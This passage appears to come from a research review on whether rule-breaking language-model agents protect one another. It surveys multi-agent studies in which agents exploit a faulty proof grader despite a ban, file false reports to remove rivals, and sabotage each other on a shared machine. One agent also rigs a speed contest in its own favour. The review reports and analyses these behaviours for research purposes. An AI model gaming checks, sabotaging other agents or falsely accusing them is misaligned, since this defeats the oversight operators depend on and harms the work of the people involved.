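The researchers did not report telling the agents to protect cheaters, but the prompts strongly influenced the agents' behavior. In the prompts, the researchers set how vengeful and how bold each agent should be, out of seven. When either trait was low, agents consistently punished very little. Agents protected cheaters only in the group where both traits were set high, so the protection may depend on the researchers having asked for vengeful characters. The paper omits the prompts' descriptions of the two traits, and those descriptions could have encouraged agents to take sides.

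In later runs, Horiguchi and colleagues replaced the two numbers with short personality descriptions, which the model wrote and rephrased. Personalities that scored well passed to the next generation. In two of five trials, cheaters soon disappeared, while in another they remained common. Groups with more cheating generally had more punishment. The published results do not separate punishment of cheaters from punishment of punishers, so they cannot show whether the protection of cheaters survived without the prescribed traits.

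### Applying the test for protection

Testing for protection means finding out whether Carla punishes Ann specifically because Ann punished Dan. Most of the experiments with artificial agents did not create the situation needed for this test.

| Experiment | Could agents identify a punisher? | Could they punish someone for punishing? |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Not relevant, since the rule ignores fines | No |
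| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Only under labels that changed every round | Not a particular punisher |
| Teo | No | Only by guessing |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Not clear from the published prompts | Yes, in a later round |
| Tewolde and colleagues | No punishment took place | No |
| Horiguchi and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

Only Horiguchi and colleagues report the relevant behaviour, and their experiment does not pass the test. They did not measure how often cheaters punished honest agents that had punished nobody, or agents that had punished another honest player. They also do not state whether the cheaters who intervened had already been fined. The agents' messages support protection as a motive, but a language model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its action.

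Niranjani and colleagues recorded every action in their games. If the agents punished one another, these records might show whether low contributors punished players who had punished other low contributors. Their motives would still be hard to tell apart, because the poorest player was removed.

A direct test would be easier with language models than with people, because researchers can replay the same moment many times and change one detail. They could show a defecting agent a round in which Ann had fined another defector and an otherwise identical round in which she had fined nobody. If the agent fined Ann 30 percent of the time in the first case and 20 percent in the second, about 300 replays of each would give researchers roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to vary the names and wording, since Teo's results changed with a single word, and to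 leave any mention of vengefulness out of the prompt.

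## Artificial agents in shared working environments

Agents that share a software project or a library of proofs rarely have a built-in way to fine one another, but they can complain about a rule-breaker, stop working with it or interfere with its work. Three studies published between July and September 2026 found cheating, protests, false accusations and sabotage among language models in such settings. Published accounts of the studies contain no clear case of one rule-breaker protecting another, and two of the studies suggest why a rule-breaker might prefer not to.

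### A swarm with a faulty grader

Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026. Its researchers gave 100 agents running the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a form a computer could check. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that the agents had a public message board, private messages and a library that displayed every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating. The first agent to submit an accepted proof closed that problem to the others.

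After 57 minutes, the agents had solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that made the automatic grader accept submissions that proved nothing. Others copied the method from the library, and some passed it on in private messages. Within another 27 minutes, the agents had used up the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and used the flaw |
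| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed it |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the flaw, 24 did not exploit it. Some of those that switched to cheating decided that the threat to reject fraudulent proofs was a bluff, since such proofs kept passing. Others had lost problems to cheating agents while working on genuine proofs. If the 14 cheating agents took all 34 remaining problems, they averaged 2.4 problems each in under half an hour, whereas the whole swarm had averaged 0.37 per agent in the first hour.

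*100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, from The Next Web, describes what the whistleblowing agents did. Prover-beta examined the library, warned three others privately and filed complaints. Prover-rho confirmed that the flaw could be exploited, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Others demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems.

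Prover-beta also stopped working in protest, but this was a weak sanction in this setting. Unlike withholding tokens from a common pot, stopping work did the cheats little harm and left them with one fewer competitor.

Kumari (2026) points out in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the agents could not remove a fraudulent proof, block another agent or impose a penalty. Their complaints went to a channel that nobody monitored during the run. The agents were asking an authority to punish the cheats, much as the self-governing groups in Niranjani and colleagues' study voted for penalties that someone else would have to impose.

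The agents had no instructions to police one another, but some may have suspected that researchers were watching. One agent, prover-phi, guessed that the organisers had planted the unsolved problems to test how it would behave. Such an agent might object to cheating because it expects to be judged, so its objection is weaker evidence of how agents act in ordinary work.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026. As of late August, he knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the swarm. He suggests that agents were unlikely to find the swarm's hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. DeepMind's library, by contrast, was open to everyone, so honest agents looking for useful techniques came across the fraud.

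### Whether the cheats defended one another

Clark, The Next Web and Kumari do not mention any cheat that defended another or answered an accuser, so it is unclear whether any did. The rules gave the cheats reasons both for and against doing so. They all gained as long as the organisers did not repair the grader, so they shared an interest in silencing complaints about the flaw. But each fraudulent proof closed a problem to the other cheats. A cheat would have gained if the organisers had disqualified a rival and reopened its problems, provided they did not also examine that cheat's own proofs.

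At least two converts, prover-zeta and prover-iota, reported the flaw to the organisers although they had taken part in the cheating. They resemble the soldier in the example based on Heckathorn's work, who breaks a rule while pressing his comrades to obey it. An agent that has already collected credit can gain if the organisers stop others from using the same trick. Or it may have reported the flaw because it thought agents should report bugs. Neither motive involves protecting the other cheaters.

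### Reports as a weapon

The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports that the DeepMind researchers recommend graduated sanctions and rules that the agents choose collectively. But Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that agents can misuse a power to sanction. In their simulations, agents could report one another to the platform that hosted them.

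| Environment | What agents tried to gain | Example of a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Votes from 64 simulated users for posts that advertised a product | Do not make deceptive claims |
| Chatbots | A majority among five simulated users who compared two answers to the same request | Do not help with illegal activity |
| Fishing | Fish from a shared lake whose stock could collapse | Harvest sustainably |

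Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. Half the agents were supposed to behave well and half badly. To produce the badly behaved agents, Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned some copies of a Qwen3 model on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to these environments. They prompted other copies to win at all costs, and some of these prompts also hinted that the agents should misuse reports or told them to.

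Under the simplest mechanism, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported, and the removed agent earned nothing afterwards. The badly trained agents broke the norms more often than the well-trained ones. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the badly trained agents also filed many more false reports, and the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as it removed violators. Some of the badly trained agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent to eliminate a competitor.

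In the fishing environment, however, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. At its most productive, the lake replaces 225 fish per round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents, but one agent may take up to 100. Removing an agent that takes 100 therefore saves about nine times as many fish as removing one that takes 11. In marketing, compliant and deceptive rivals both attract votes, so a competitor gains from removing either.

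The fishing result looks like the selfish punishment in Eldakar and colleagues' model, but it depends on how the agents became bad. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishing environment too, and most agents were gone within three rounds.

The counts of false reports are less certain than they appear, because a relatively cheap model judged who had broken a norm. Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a stronger judge, which found violations by 13 percent of the agents the first judge had cleared in marketing, 28 percent in the chatbot environment and 37 percent in fishing. Some reports counted as false were therefore probably justified. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between well-trained and badly trained agents, since the same judge assessed the reports of both.

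The chatbot prompts may also have encouraged misuse by instructing every agent, in a single sentence, to think about improving its leaderboard position and about whether its last opponent deserved a report. Marketing agents misused reports even without this hint.

### How false reports differ from antisocial punishment

A false report against a compliant agent resembles the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues observed among students in 16 cities, because both penalize someone who behaved well. But the students had to pay for each fine they imposed, while the agents could report others for free. A report could also remove a competitor permanently, whereas a fine took only a few tokens from one rival.

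Revenge is unlikely to explain the false reports, although it is the best-supported explanation for similar behavior in people. The agents saw a list of those that the platform had removed but did not learn who had reported whom, and removed agents could not file reports. Rivalry fits better, since the agents were competing for a limited number of votes or fish.

Ye and Steinhardt found about the same rate of false reports among 16 marketing agents as among 64. If rivalry is the motive, one might expect more false reports in the smaller group, where each removal brings a larger gain. Provided that every user votes, removing one agent gives each of the others an average of 0.27 extra votes per round in the group of 16, but only 0.016 in the group of 64. Even the smaller gain may be worth having, since an agent loses nothing by reporting, but the agents may also have ignored the size of the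 gain.

### Making false reports less useful

A platform can have another model check each report before it removes anyone. This helps, but an agent whose false report is rejected can file another in the next round. Ye and Steinhardt therefore tested a rule that removes a reporter if the check finds no violation. This is second-order punishment of an unjustified punisher, like the fines on people who punished cooperators in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiments. The rule's weakness is that it can remove an honest agent over a single mistake, either the agent's own or the checker's.

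Their alternative gives each agent a reliability score, which determines how much attention its reports receive. If the checks have confirmed *v* of its reports and rejected *f*, its score is

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty).

In the simpler version, the penalty equals *f*, the number of false reports. In the escalating version, it is 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), so each false report adds a larger penalty than the one before. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When one agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion score, and checks the target once that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check. The platform removes the target only if the check finds a violation.

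The table shows what happens to an agent that has filed only false reports, and how many accurate ones it would need to get back to 2/3.

| False reports | Score, simple penalty | Accurate reports needed | Score, escalating penalty | Accurate reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Under the simple penalty, an agent can keep its score at 2/3 while a third of its reports are false. It could therefore file 100 false reports among 300, compared with only nine under the escalating penalty. An honest agent that makes one mistake loses influence but stays in the environment. The calculation assumes that the check is always right and that the agent does not adapt its strategy to its current score.

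The next table compares how well the mechanisms distinguished norm violators from compliant agents. Random removal would score 1, and a mechanism that always removed violators at twice the rate of compliant agents would score 2.

| Mechanism | Marketing, badly trained | Chatbots, badly trained | Fishing, badly trained | Marketing, told to misuse reports | Chatbots, told to misuse reports | Fishing, told to misuse reports |
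|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| Reliability, simple penalty | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Reliability, escalating penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

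Removing false reporters worked best against agents told to misuse reports, because these agents filed so many that the platform soon caught them. Against badly trained chatbots, it did worse than random removal. The escalating penalty was the safest choice for a platform that does not know what kind of agent it faces. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations that Ye and Steinhardt tested, including six not shown here, and never scored below 1.77.

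The scores vary a good deal from run to run. In marketing with badly trained agents, the escalating penalty scored 2.76 over eight runs but 3.40 in a separate set of four, so small differences in the table mean little. The scores measure only whom the platform removed, not whether the threat of removal made the remaining agents behave better.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. No rule or sanction started the conflict that followed. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

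With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the shared machine and disguised their own work as another agent's. Anthropic classified the endings as follows.

- In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out.
- In a settlement by passivity, all but one of the agents refused to go on.
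- In a truce, all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Some conflicts were still unsettled when the time ran out.

The endings differed greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, ended by force or did not end. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

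The agents escalated, but they were not retaliating for a justified sanction. When Ann fines Dan for keeping his tokens, he has broken a rule that both of them know. Here, every agent was following its user's instructions, and the first harm was a side effect of that work. One agent installed its version of the program, and another found its own version missing and took this for hostility. It then attacked the supposed saboteur, which now had a real attack to respond to. The initial mistake resembles the errors of perception that set contrite players against each other.

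Some agents also left programs running that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, so the conflict could continue without anyone deciding to continue it. In the chain model, such a program keeps the number of replies per attack at 1 or more for as long as the rival keeps working, which prevents the conflict from dying out by itself.

Agents reached a truce when they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and no hostile intentions. Many then removed their sabotage, left written apologies and asked for a human to decide. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest. In one contest, the agent responsible for the Rust version looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. That agent won, and the others gave up their own assignments.

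Agents running the more capable Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, and in some episodes they reversed a victory by force before agreeing to a truce, so greater capability did not simply make agents more peaceful. The high rate of truces may also be partly due to the agents' similarity. Anthropic found elsewhere that copies of a model tend to make the same choices, as when 18 of 30 agents independently gave part of a project the same name. An agent's own copies are probably more likely than a different model to accept a truce it proposes.

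### What the cases can show about protection

To show that one rule-breaker protects another, researchers need a situation in which one faces a sanction and the other can influence that sanction. None of the three studies was designed to create this situation.

| Study | How often researchers repeated it | Could a rule-breaker identify its accuser? | Could it act against the accuser? |
|---|---|---|---|
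| DeepMind's swarm | More than one run | Yes, if the accuser spoke publicly | Only by sending messages |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Eight runs per setting | Not from the platform | Yes, by reporting a suspect |
| Anthropic | 120 episodes per model | There was no accusation of breaking a shared rule | Not relevant |

The Next Web reports that the behaviour in DeepMind's swarm recurred in independent runs but does not say how many, and the shares of cheats and whistleblowers seem to come from a single run. Ye and Steinhardt repeated the test of the simplest mechanism with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, and again found mostly false reports in marketing and chatbots and mostly accurate ones in fishing. Anthropic's 120 episodes show fairly precisely how its conflicts ended, but the setting had no defectors, so more episodes could not show whether agents protect them.

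The closest thing to protection in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations was a handful of private messages. In the fishing environment, some badly trained agents proposed secret agreements to overharvest, and some threatened to report competitors. Two agents that agree to overharvest may also agree not to report each other, which would lower the expected punishment of both. A threat could also silence a possible accuser, though it might benefit only the sender.

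A small change to DeepMind's set-up would produce better evidence. Researchers could let the agents vote on whether to strike a suspicious proof from the library and reopen its problem. A cheat that voted to keep a rival's fraudulent proof would give up its own chance at that problem. If cheats did this only when the rival had used the same trick as they had, they would probably be protecting themselves from the next vote. If they also defended frauds unrelated to their own, that would be harder to explain without some concern for the other cheats.
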